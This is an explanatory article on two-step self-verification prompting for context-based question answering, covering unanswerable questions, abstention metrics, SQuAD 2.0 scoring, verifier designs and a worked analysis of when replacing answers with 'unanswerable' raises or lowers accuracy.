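# Two-step self-verification prompting and its limits

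## Answering from a supplied text, and when no answer is the right one

Large language models often answer a question about a text even when the text doesn't contain the answer. Two-step self-verification prompting is meant to prevent this. The model first answers the question from the text, and a second prompt then asks it whether the text contains evidence for that answer. If the model replies "no", the answer is changed to "unanswerable".

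The underlying task is reading comprehension, or question answering over a context. A system receives a question and a passage, the context, and has to answer from that passage alone. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, contrast this with questions asked without a text, which a model has to answer from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it retains from training in its parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). Working from a text makes sense when the text is more authoritative or more recent than the model's parametric knowledge. Typical uses are extracting facts from documents, checking a claim against a source, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches passages and the model composes its answer from them.

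### One question and three texts

Suppose a language model is asked, "What is the currency of Germany now?" Any current model has the answer in its parametric knowledge, but the right reply still depends on the context. The third context below comes from Basmov and colleagues, and the other two are variations on it.

| Context | Relation to the model's memory | Correct reply from the context |
|---|---|---|
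| The euro is the currency of Germany now. | States what the model remembers | The euro |
| Germany has sixteen federal states. | Omits the answer | Unanswerable |
| The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now. | Contradicts what the model remembers | The Deutsche Mark |

With the first context, a correct reply doesn't show whether the model used the text or its memory, since both lead to "the euro". The third context separates the two because the correct answer according to the text, "the Deutsche Mark", is false in the real world. One of the models that Basmov and colleagues tested replied "The Euro" instead.

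A question is unanswerable from a supplied text when nobody could draw its answer from that text, even if the answer is known elsewhere. The same question becomes answerable as soon as someone supplies a better text. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, failed to recognize an unanswerable question. The context was one sentence, that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the question was whether Gates is the founder of Microsoft. The model replied "yes", which is true but not supported by the sentence. The reply Zhou and colleagues wanted was "I don't know".

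Such gaps also arise naturally. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, taken from two collections of information-seeking questions. Some were malformed or rested on a false premise. Others were factual questions with answers on the web, and they counted as unanswerable only because the retrieval step had not found an article containing the answer. These differ from questions about unsolved problems, which no additional text would help answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of when models decline to answer, makes the same distinction, separating questions with no agreed answer from questions whose context lacks a necessary detail.

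A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question can be answered from the supplied text, because the model may already know the answer. It can be certain, and correct, that Germany uses the euro even though the passage about federal states doesn't mention it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) accounts for this by sorting cases into answerable questions answered correctly, answerable questions answered wrongly, and unanswerable questions. The usual method, which estimates how uncertain the model is about its answer and rejects everything past a threshold, addresses the difference between right and wrong answers. Telling answerable from unanswerable questions required a different signal in all five models studied, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

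A model is context-faithful if it answers from the context even when its parametric knowledge suggests a different answer. Zhou and colleagues apply this definition to both difficult rows in the table. The model should give the text's answer when text and memory conflict, and decline to answer when the text doesn't contain one. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for models that accept new evidence despite strong conflicting memories. This includes the Deutsche Mark example but not the sixteen states.

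An answer can be faithful to its context and still be wrong about the world, and some researchers would rather the model gave no answer in that case. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a wrong answer and counted every answer to them as a failure, reasoning that a reliable system should notice bad evidence and decline. By that standard, a model given the Deutsche Mark sentence should decline to answer, whereas context-faithfulness requires it to answer "the Deutsche Mark". Neither standard is mistaken, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other, so scores from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable.

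### Declining to answer

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes replies of "I don't know", hedged or conflicting replies, and refusals for safety reasons. Experiments on reading comprehension usually need something easier to count. Basmov and colleagues instructed their models to return the word "None" when the context did not answer the question. Other systems return "unanswerable" for the same purpose.

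An abstention can be a mistake too. False abstention is abstaining on a question that the context does answer, as when a model reads that the euro is Germany's currency and returns "None". Other authors call it over-abstention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, measure the two sides separately:

- abstention rate = abstentions on questions that call for abstention ÷ all questions that call for abstention
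- over-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions

The first should be high and the second low. A model that always abstains scores 100% on both, so the first figure means little without the second. Setiawan counts a false abstention only on questions that the model answers correctly when it has good passages and permission to abstain. This avoids penalising a model for declining questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

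Models that abstain more often on unanswerable questions tend to abstain more often on answerable ones too. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory Unanswerablity*, gave three models the same questions with two kinds of prompt, one of which included instructions for questions with no answer. These instructions raised the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5's score for spotting unanswerable questions in one dataset from 37.3 to 91.5. Across models and datasets, they also lowered the quality of answers to answerable questions by 8.3% on average. The instructions helped overall, but part of the gain came from models abstaining more often on answerable and unanswerable questions alike.

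More recent models still have this problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option present and once with it removed. With the correct option present, the models abstained on between 0% and 63% of questions. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. Much of the abstaining therefore reflected a model's general tendency to abstain and had little to do with whether an answer was available.

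### SQuAD 2.0 and its scoring

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, the standard test of abstention in reading comprehension. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question had an answer in its Wikipedia paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

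The unanswerable questions were meant to be hard to recognise. Crowdworkers saw a paragraph, along with existing answerable questions as models, and wrote up to five questions that were impossible to answer from that paragraph alone. Each question had to refer to things mentioned in the paragraph, so that counting shared words would not expose it. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, so a question asking for a company needed a paragraph that mentioned one. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of certain whales. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph never names it, but the nearby "Bald Eagle Protection Act" looks like a plausible answer.

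For both machines and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted decoy phrase. Rajpurkar and colleagues also inspected 100 of these questions by hand to see what made them unanswerable. The writer had swapped a name, number or date in 21, used an antonym in 20, and used a negation in 9. Another 24 asked for something the paragraph did not imply. Seven turned out to be answerable, so the labels contain some noise.

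A wrong answer in SQuAD 2.0 thus usually comes from the paragraph itself, whereas the one in the Microsoft example came from memory. The dataset was designed to catch careless reading, and it is a much weaker test of whether a model can set aside what it learned in training.

Scoring uses two measures. Exact match gives 1 point if the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, after minor differences such as capital letters and punctuation are ignored, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, and R the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced, then

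F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the question is which act dates from 1940. The reference answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", and a system returns "Eagle Protection Act". Its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/4, so its F1 is about 0.86, but its exact match score is 0.

Abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 1 on both measures, and any other response earns 0. Abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, the same as a completely wrong answer, because an abstention shares no words with the reference answer. The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. Of the 8,862 questions in the test set, 4,332 are unanswerable, so a system that abstains every time scores 48.9.

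A single average of this kind can hide false abstention. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, half of them unanswerable, one system answers 40 of the answerable questions correctly, abstains on 6 of them, and abstains on 35 of the unanswerable ones. A second system, which abstains more often, answers 30 of the answerable questions correctly, abstains on the other 20, and abstains on 45 of the unanswerable ones. Both have an exact-match score of 75, but the false abstention rate is 12% for the first and 40% for the second.

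In 2018 the best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried had an F1 of 66.3, against 89.5 for people. In June 2021 a combination of several models reached 93.2 on Stanford's leaderboard, above the human score. However, general-purpose language models did not automatically have the same skill. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025, on 20 datasets including SQuAD 2.0, and concluded that abstention was still an unsolved problem. The models were generally right when they abstained, but they abstained too rarely. SQuAD 2.0 remains in use, for instance in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which examines why models answer when they should decline.

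### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that SQuAD 2.0 requires a system to judge whether a paragraph entails that a certain phrase is the answer. Such judgements have their own field of research, natural language inference (NLI), where the task is to decide how one piece of text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. NLI has three labels, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated for their crowdworkers using a photo caption as the premise, "Two dogs are running through a field."

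- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors." Given the premise, this is definitely true.
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This might be true, but the premise does not settle it.
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch." Given the premise, this is definitely false.

Bowman and colleagues told the crowdworkers to use only the caption "and what you know about the world". Some outside knowledge is unavoidable, since the first label depends on knowing that dogs are animals. A context-faithful reader has to use knowledge of that kind while ignoring the fact that Germany uses the euro, and no sharp rule separates the two.

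When a text omits the answer, the corresponding label is neutral. The sentence about sixteen federal states, for example, neither entails nor contradicts any claim about currency. People agree least on this label. Bowman and colleagues collected four further judgements on each of about 57,000 pairs and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

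### Why a second look seemed promising

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, observed that people tend to find a plausible answer first and then check whether anything in the text conflicts with it, but the reading systems of the time did not do this check. Judging a proposed answer also looks easier than finding an answer, because it only requires deciding whether the text supports it.

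## The procedure, from first answer to final label

Basmov and colleagues build the procedure from two prompts and a fixed rule for combining the replies:

1. Give the model the context and the question. Tell it to use only the context, and to return "None" if the context does not answer the question.
2. If the model returns "None", stop. The final label is "unanswerable".
3. Otherwise, ask the model whether the context contains evidence for the answer it gave.
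4. If it replies "no", change the answer to "unanswerable". If it replies "yes", keep the answer.

Item 1 is the first step, item 3 is the check, and item 4 is the replacement rule. Because "None" ends the procedure, the check applies only to answers, not to abstentions.

### The wording of the prompts

In the first step, a basic prompt supplies the context and the question and sets the format of the reply. One version for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked for the "shortest possible answer", or "None" if no single span (an unbroken stretch of words) in the text could answer the question. The version for the open models LLaMA 2 and Mixtral asked for "the minimal span word for word that best answers the question". None of the prompts included worked examples, because the test sentences followed such regular patterns that a model could have copied the right behavior from examples without understanding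 the text.

The second part is an explicit instruction to rely on the text alone, placed before the basic prompt. Basmov and colleagues call this instructed prompting and credit it to Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4's instruction was to "ignore your own world knowledge", while LLaMA 2's was to give an answer "exclusively informed by the content of the text". The wording differs because Basmov and colleagues searched for a suitable instruction for each model, using 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions, half of them unanswerable. The instruction alone improved results for most models, so measuring what the check adds requires comparing the full procedure with instructed prompting, not with the basic prompt.

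Basmov and colleagues do not give the wording of the check or say whether it continues the first conversation or starts a new one. The check could read, for example: "Here are a text, a question and a proposed answer. Does the text contain evidence for the proposed answer? Reply yes or no."

The published scores come from runs with a strict format filter, which accepted a reply only if it matched a span of the context or began with "None". After any other reply the model had to try again, and after 15 failed attempts the question counted as skipped. The filter therefore rejected some wrong answers that one might credit the check with catching. For example, it would reject the reply "The euro" to the sentence about the Deutsche Mark before any check took place, because the reply is neither a span of the context nor "None". The answers that reached the check were phrases from the context, so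 the check only had to decide whether the context supported them as answers.

### One question through every branch

The table shows the procedure, without the format filter, applied to the question "What is the currency of Germany now?" The first context states that the Deutsche Mark is the currency. The second, also from Basmov and colleagues, states only that it may be, which makes the question unanswerable. The replies are hypothetical.

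| Context | First reply | Check | Final label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Deutsche Mark **is** the currency of Germany now. | None | Not run | Unanswerable | No |
| Same | The Deutsche Mark | Yes | The Deutsche Mark | Yes |
| Same | The Deutsche Mark | No | Unanswerable | No |
| Same | The euro | Yes | The euro | No |
| Same | The euro | No | Unanswerable | No |
| The Deutsche Mark **may be** the currency of Germany now. | None | Not run | Unanswerable | Yes |
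| Same | The Deutsche Mark | Yes | The Deutsche Mark | No |
| Same | The Deutsche Mark | No | Unanswerable | Yes |

Replacement turns a wrong result into a right one only in the last row. In the third row, it replaces a correct answer with a false abstention. When the model answers "the euro" to the first context, a "no" from the check removes that unsupported answer, but the final label is still wrong because the procedure doesn't search again for "the Deutsche Mark". It also doesn't correct the false abstention in the first row.

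### A trained reader and a trained verifier

Systems that check a candidate answer existed before prompting. For *Read + Verify*, Hu and colleagues trained two neural networks on SQuAD 2.0. The first, a reader, picks a candidate answer from the passage and estimates the probability that the question has no answer. The second, a verifier, checks whether the text supports the candidate.

A verifier needs a candidate to examine even when the question is unanswerable, and earlier readers had no training in finding one. Hu and colleagues trained theirs to pick the planted decoy phrase in those cases. They also addressed a flaw in how readers estimated answerability. A reader of this kind gives every span a score s and gives "no answer" a score z, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

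P(no answer) = e^z / (e^z + Σ e^s),

where the sum runs over all spans. A tempting decoy has a high s, which lowers P(no answer) on exactly the questions where it should be high. The remedy was an extra training objective that depended on z alone. Without it, the reader's accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions fell from 73.1% to 69.8%.

The verifier sees the question, the candidate and the one sentence that contains the candidate. Hu and colleagues left out the rest of the passage because the mismatch usually lies between a few words of the question and a few words of that sentence. A question might ask about the decline of rainforests, for instance, when the sentence describes their spread. They tried three architectures:

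- **Sequential:** joins the sentence, question and candidate into one string and feeds it to OpenAI's first GPT model, with further training for this task. Accuracy on answerability was 74.5%.
- **Interactive:** encodes the sentence and the question separately, then matches the words of each against the other. Accuracy was 74.6%.
- **Hybrid:** merges the outputs of both and classifies the result. Accuracy was 76.2%.

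To reach a final label, the system averages the reader's and the verifier's no-answer probabilities, and abstains if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the reader's probability is 0.6 and the verifier's is 0.2. The reader alone would abstain, but the average is 0.4, so the system answers. The reader's abstention would have been final under the replacement rule of Basmov and colleagues.

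Adding the hybrid verifier raised F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set from 73.7 to 74.8 with the best reader, and from 69.1 to 71.5 with a simpler one. With the simpler reader, false abstentions fell from 17.0% of all questions to 11.3%, while wrong answers to unanswerable questions rose from 10.2% to 11.8%. The verifier helped mainly by restoring answers that the reader would have withheld. A check that can only remove answers cannot produce this gain, so *Read + Verify* is weaker support for two-step prompting than the resemblance suggests.

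Hu and colleagues also examined 50 unanswerable questions that the full system got wrong. None of them was unanswerable because of a negation. In 46% of them, the passage either lacked the information the question asked for or contained nothing that met a condition in the question.

### What the check gets to see

Basmov and colleagues ask a single question about each answer. Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2023), in *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering*, checked first for relevance and then for support. They had GPT-3.5 answer 6,980 questions without a context, then searched more than 8 million passages for evidence, using the question and answer together as the query. In the relevance check, the model judged whether its own answer and the retrieved passage each addressed the question directly. If either did not, the pair received the label "Not Related" and skipped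 the support check. For the remaining pairs, the second prompt asked whether "the evidence provided supports the given answer". Basmov and colleagues do not print the wording of their comparable check.

The relevance check is useful for replies that make no claim a passage could support, such as an apology for having no access to live weather data. But it also rejected many good passages. Huo and colleagues inspected 100 passages from their stronger search method that the model had judged not to answer the question. They judged that 62 did answer it. The model rejected one passage that named the right spreadsheet function, COUNTIFS, because it also described other functions.

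Huo and colleagues put the accuracy of verification at over 80%. With the stronger search method, 82 of 100 inspected "yes" verdicts and 90 of 100 inspected "no" verdicts were correct. But there were 3,794 "yes" verdicts in total and only 245 "no" verdicts. At those rates, the check would have caught about 220 unsupported answers and passed about 680. By this rough estimate, it missed three quarters of the answers it was meant to catch, even though more than 80% of its verdicts were correct.

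Many of the wrong "yes" verdicts were for answers that made several claims, only some of which the passage supported. Splitting answers into single statements barely helped, with 17 of 100 "supported" verdicts still wrong. In another case, the model accepted a county's 2015 population as evidence for a different figure in 2019. It also sometimes attributed phrases to the passage that appeared only in the answer.

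Leaving the answer out of the checking prompt might prevent that last error. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts a response, writes questions to check the draft's claims, answers them, and then revises the response. In the "factored" version, each verification question goes into a separate prompt that omits the draft. For example, if a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the verification question is where she was born. The model answers Chicago and removes her from the revised list.

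In one experiment, Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, listed members of Wikipedia categories. In its ordinary responses, 12% of the items were correct. This rose to 15% when the model answered the verification questions with the draft in view, and to 22% when the draft was hidden. The 22% came from open questions; with yes/no questions and the draft still hidden, 19% of the items were correct. In examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

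Basmov and colleagues use a yes/no question about an answer that is already in the model's prompt, and both of these features did worse in the tests by Dhuliawala and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect, since those tests supplied no context and the model answered every verification question from parametric knowledge. With a context, the equivalent would be to ask again in a fresh prompt what Germany's currency is according to the text, and then compare the two answers. Even this would fail if both answers ignored the word "may".

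### When the check takes place

Multi-hop questions require facts from several passages, and a mistake about the first fact can make everything after it wrong. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), designed for these questions, checks each reasoning step before the model goes on to the next. Each step must state one relation between two entities, and the passages must support it. If they do not, the verifier identifies the type of error, explains it and suggests a correction, and the model tries again.

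One question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. In its first step, the model placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage described a town there called Eden. The model checked this step and approved it. The *SAFE* verifier rejected it, citing another passage that puts Lake Eden in the Canadian province of Alberta.

Across five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was 76.7% without verification, 75.2% when the models checked their own steps and 85.6% with *SAFE*. With self-checking, though, more answers matched the reference wording exactly (52.4%, up from 48.9%). A smaller test with GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 OpenAI model, showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 86.7% without verification, 84.3% with self-checking and 90.0% with *SAFE*.

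These results favor a separate verifier over self-checking, but they do not show how much of the advantage comes from the verifier being separate. Kwon and colleagues trained their verifier on 11,500 examples from the same three collections that supplied the test questions, whereas the self-checking models had no such training. The main test contained only questions that the passages answer, so it measured how well *SAFE* repairs answers, not how well it abstains. In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed a necessary passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Retrieving passages with those queries raised accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%. When a search is possible, a failed check can therefore lead to retrieving more passages instead of the label "unanswerable".

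A system can also assess support before it answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, calls this approach Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the pieces of information it would need, states a factual claim for each, and rates its confidence in each claim. In the main version, the system averages the m ratings,

s̄ = (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m,

and lets the model answer only if s̄ reaches a threshold. The claims come from parametric knowledge, so the method measures how sure the model is of its memory and not whether a supplied text supports an answer.

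Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. At a threshold of 0.90, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6%. Of the questions on which they abstained, 31% were ones that the same models got wrong under ordinary prompting. That figure would have been about 13% if they had abstained at random, so the ratings help somewhat to identify wrong answers. But in more than two thirds of abstentions, the models withheld an answer that would have been right.

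When a model answers from a supplied text, the nearest equivalent is to ask first whether the text answers the question, and to request an answer only if the reply is yes. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024) describe this order in *Question*, a comparison of models on SQuAD 2.0, and combine both steps in a single prompt to halve the number of calls. With that prompt, LLaMA 3.1 70B correctly abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-4 Turbo on 49%.

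Asking beforehand avoids showing the model an answer that it might just endorse, but it cannot catch a wrong answer to an answerable question. The sentence that the Deutsche Mark is Germany's currency would pass, and the model could then still reply "the euro". A check after the answer could reject that reply.

### A different method called self-verification

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use the same term for a different procedure in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*. Their method chooses among several candidate answers to a reasoning problem by working backward from each one.

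Suppose a shirt costs $12, a hat costs $5, and the question is what they cost together. The model has produced two candidate answers, $17 and $19. The method adds one candidate to the problem as a known fact, hides one of the original numbers, and asks the model to work out the hidden number. If the shirt's price is hidden, the model should recover the original $12 from a total of $17, but should get $14 from a total of $19. The method repeats this for the other numbers, several times each, and selects the candidate with the most matches to the original problem.

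On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 60.8% to 65.1%. The gain shrank to 0.3 points when the model already took a majority vote over many attempts. Weng and colleagues also devised a version for non-numerical questions, which asks whether all the statements, including the candidate answer, are correct. This version is closer to an evidence check, but it added only 0.4 points on a test of commonsense knowledge. Both versions always select one of the candidate answers, so neither can abstain.

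### The cost in calls

Every check means running the model again. The table counts the calls for one question, leaving out retries for badly formatted replies.

| Method | Calls to a model |
|---|---|
| Single prompt (Fischer and colleagues) | 1 |
| Two-step self-verification (Basmov and colleagues) | 1 after "None", otherwise 2 |
| Relevance, then support (Huo and colleagues) | 3 or 4, plus a search |
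| Confidence before answering (Şenol), with m claims | m + 1 to abstain, m + 2 to answer |
| Factored Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala and colleagues), with n verification questions | n + 3 |
| Step-by-step verification (Kwon and colleagues) | Fewer than 15 on average |

The backward method of Weng and colleagues requires more model calls than most of these methods. With K candidates, R hidden numbers and P repetitions, verification alone takes K × R × P calls.

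Two-step self-verification takes comparatively little compute. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions in the first step and abstains on 30, the procedure takes 170 calls. The check has to include the context again, so when the document is long, each answered question requires the model to process nearly twice as much text. Storing and reusing the computation for text the model has already processed can avoid much of this extra work. *SAFE*, which sends the same passages to its models many times, avoided 89% of its input processing this way.

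## What replacing answers does to accuracy

The replacement rule only removes answers. It raises accuracy each time the check rejects an answer to an unanswerable question and lowers it each time the check rejects a correct answer.

Five quantities decide the balance:

- u: the share of questions that are unanswerable
- h: the share of unanswerable questions that the first step answers anyway
- c: the share of answerable questions that the first step answers correctly
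- r: the chance that the check rejects an answer to an unanswerable question
- f: the chance that the check rejects a correct answer

Before the check, the model is right when it abstains on an unanswerable question or answers an answerable one correctly:

accuracy before = u(1 − h) + (1 − u)c

The check converts a share r of the answers to unanswerable questions into correct abstentions, and leaves only a share 1 − f of the correct answers standing:

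accuracy after = u(1 − h) + u·h·r + (1 − u)·c·(1 − f)

Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the rule:

change in accuracy = u·h·r − (1 − u)·c·f

The procedure breaks even when the two terms are equal. Accuracy rises only if

r / f > (1 − u)·c / (u·h).

The left side is the rate at which the check rejects answers to unanswerable questions, divided by the rate at which it rejects correct answers. The right side is the number of correct answers that reach the check for each answer to an unanswerable question. If the check's ratio is four, it raises accuracy only when fewer than four correct answers reach it for each answer to an unanswerable question.

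Wrong answers to answerable questions do not appear in the formula, because the "unanswerable" that replaces them is wrong too. Rejecting one leaves accuracy the same, but the user receives one wrong answer fewer. (Under F1 the replacement can even cost something, since a partly correct answer loses its partial credit.)

### Three cases

The cases below use r = 0.785 and f = 0.175. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) reports these rates for one NLI model acting as a verifier on SQuAD 2.0. The values of u and h, and c = 0.85, are assumptions. Counts are per 10,000 questions.

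| Assumed test | Answers to unanswerable questions | Of these, removed | Correct answers | Of these, removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.5, h = 1 | 5,000 | 3,925 | 4,250 | 744 | +31.8 points |
| u = 0.5, h = 0.15 | 750 | 589 | 4,250 | 744 | −1.6 points |
| u = 0.1, h = 1 | 1,000 | 785 | 7,650 | 1,339 | −5.5 points |

The check is the same in all three rows. It rejects answers to unanswerable questions about 4.5 times as often as it rejects correct answers. This raises accuracy when similar numbers of each reach the check, but lowers it when correct answers outnumber answers to unanswerable questions by more than five to one. When half the questions are unanswerable, accuracy rises only if the first step answers more than 19% of the unanswerable ones. If the first step never abstains, accuracy rises only if more than 16% of the questions are unanswerable. The check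 can therefore improve accuracy on a benchmark like SQuAD 2.0, where about half the questions are unanswerable, but reduce it for users who mostly ask questions their documents answer.

The middle row probably overstates how well the check works. Chen and colleagues obtained r by having a question-answering model propose an answer to every unanswerable question, easy or hard. A first step that answers only 15% of them has already declined the obvious ones, so its remaining answers are the ones most likely to pass the check. If r were 0.5 on those, the loss would be 3.7 points instead of 1.6. The value of f may not apply here either, because it comes from reference answers written by people and not from a model's own correct answers.

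### Tests that cannot show a loss

When every question in a test is unanswerable, u equals 1 and the second term of the formula disappears, so the change in accuracy is h·r, which cannot be negative. A check that always returns "no" scores 100% on such a test, but would score only 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. This applies to the modal texts of Basmov and colleagues, such as the sentence that the Deutsche Mark may be Germany's currency, which are designed so that abstaining is the right response.

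Scoring the answerable and unanswerable halves of a test separately avoids the problem. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) did this with 2,900 multiple-choice questions that came without a context. Each question had an "I don't know/None of the above" option, which was correct for half of them. On questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of South India, GPT-4 Turbo answered 48.0% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 32.8% of the unanswerable ones. With a prompt that put severe pressure on the model to avoid wrong answers, it answered 38.4% correctly and abstained on 62.2%. Scoring only the unanswerable half would have shown the 29-point gain in abstention but missed the loss of almost 10 points in accuracy on the answerable half.

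An extra check of the question can also make a model worse both at answering answerable questions and at rejecting contradictory ones. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model from Google, had to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions that the model correctly labelled for rejection fell from 30% to 5%. The result covers one prompt and one model, and the labelling came before the answer, so it is weak evidence about checks made afterwards. But it suggests that an extra verification step can lose far more correct answers than the 17.5% assumed above.

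### Coverage and error among the answers

In practice a wrong answer is often worse than a false abstention, which at least tells the user to look elsewhere, but accuracy treats them alike. A fairer description uses two measures, which Şenol defines in this way. If a system gives C correct and W wrong answers to N questions, then

coverage = (C + W) / N

error among the answers = W / (C + W).

If a test includes unanswerable questions, any answer to one of them counts toward W. Every rejection lowers coverage, whether or not the answer was wrong. The error rate among the remaining answers falls as long as the check rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. This is much easier to achieve than the break-even condition for accuracy.

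The next table applies both measures to the three cases, before and after the check. It also assumes that the first step never abstains on answerable questions, so it gets the remaining 15% wrong, and that the check rejects those wrong answers at the same rate of 0.785.

| Assumed test | Accuracy | Coverage | Error among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.5, h = 1 | 42.5% → 74.3% | 100% → 47.4% | 57.5% → 26.1% |
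| u = 0.5, h = 0.15 | 85.0% → 83.4% | 57.5% → 38.3% | 26.1% → 8.4% |
| u = 0.1, h = 1 | 76.5% → 71.0% | 100% → 68.2% | 23.5% → 7.4% |

In the two cases where accuracy falls, the error rate among the answers drops by about two thirds. Someone looking up a drug dose would probably accept that trade-off, while someone searching old meeting notes might not.

Şenol's results, from questions that all had an answer, follow the same pattern. With the confidence threshold at 0.90, the error rate among the answers fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, but the share of all questions answered correctly also fell, from 86.9% to about 79%. A designer can in principle choose how much coverage to give up by moving the threshold, but coverage barely changed between thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80 (94.5% and 93.7%) because the models' confidence ratings bunched together. A check that replies only "yes" or "no" has no threshold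 to adjust, so it gives a single pair of values for each prompt.

Neither measure is enough alone, since a system can reach a very low error by answering almost nothing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, combines them with a scoring rule taken from Kalai and colleagues: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention a fixed amount t between the two. Compared with a system that always abstains, the gain is

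coverage × (accuracy among the answers − t).

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With a prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the models answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon also collected an answer to every question and kept only those whose estimated chance of being correct was above a threshold t of 0.5. This left answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. The second method had lower accuracy but a larger gain, 0.092 against 0.025. However, Moon had fitted the estimates to graded answers from the same set of questions. The advantage disappeared when estimates fitted to one dataset were applied to a harder one.

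Rejecting an answer replaces its chance of being right with t, the value of an abstention relative to a correct answer. By this rule, two-step self-verification is worth running if the share of rejected answers that were right is below t. In the case with u = 0.5 and h = 0.15, that share is about 39%, so an abstention must be worth more than about 0.39 of a correct answer.

### How often models abstain without a check

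Given the formula, h is the first figure to find out, and it is much lower for recent models. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave several models the same 10,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 validation set, 5,010 of them unanswerable. They told each model to return empty brackets when the passage did not support an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 11.3%, though newer models have since replaced both.

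The last column of the table estimates the effect of adding a check that could replace answers, which Sekharan and colleagues did not do. The estimate uses their counts and the earlier rates, r = 0.785 and f = 0.175. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches a reference answer.

| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | Correct answers (of 4,990) | Estimated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
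| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 3,236 | +14.4 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 3,610 | +9.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 3,576 | +5.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 4,220 | −3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 3,937 | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after training on SQuAD 2.0 | 5.4% | 4,684 | −6.1 points |

The same check would raise accuracy for the three open models as released and lower it for the other three. Claude Opus 4.6 answered only 426 unanswerable questions, so even a check that caught all of them would lower accuracy if it also rejected more than 10.8% of the correct answers. The two commercial models had few false abstentions, 165 for Claude and 171 for Gemini, each a little over 3% of the answerable questions.

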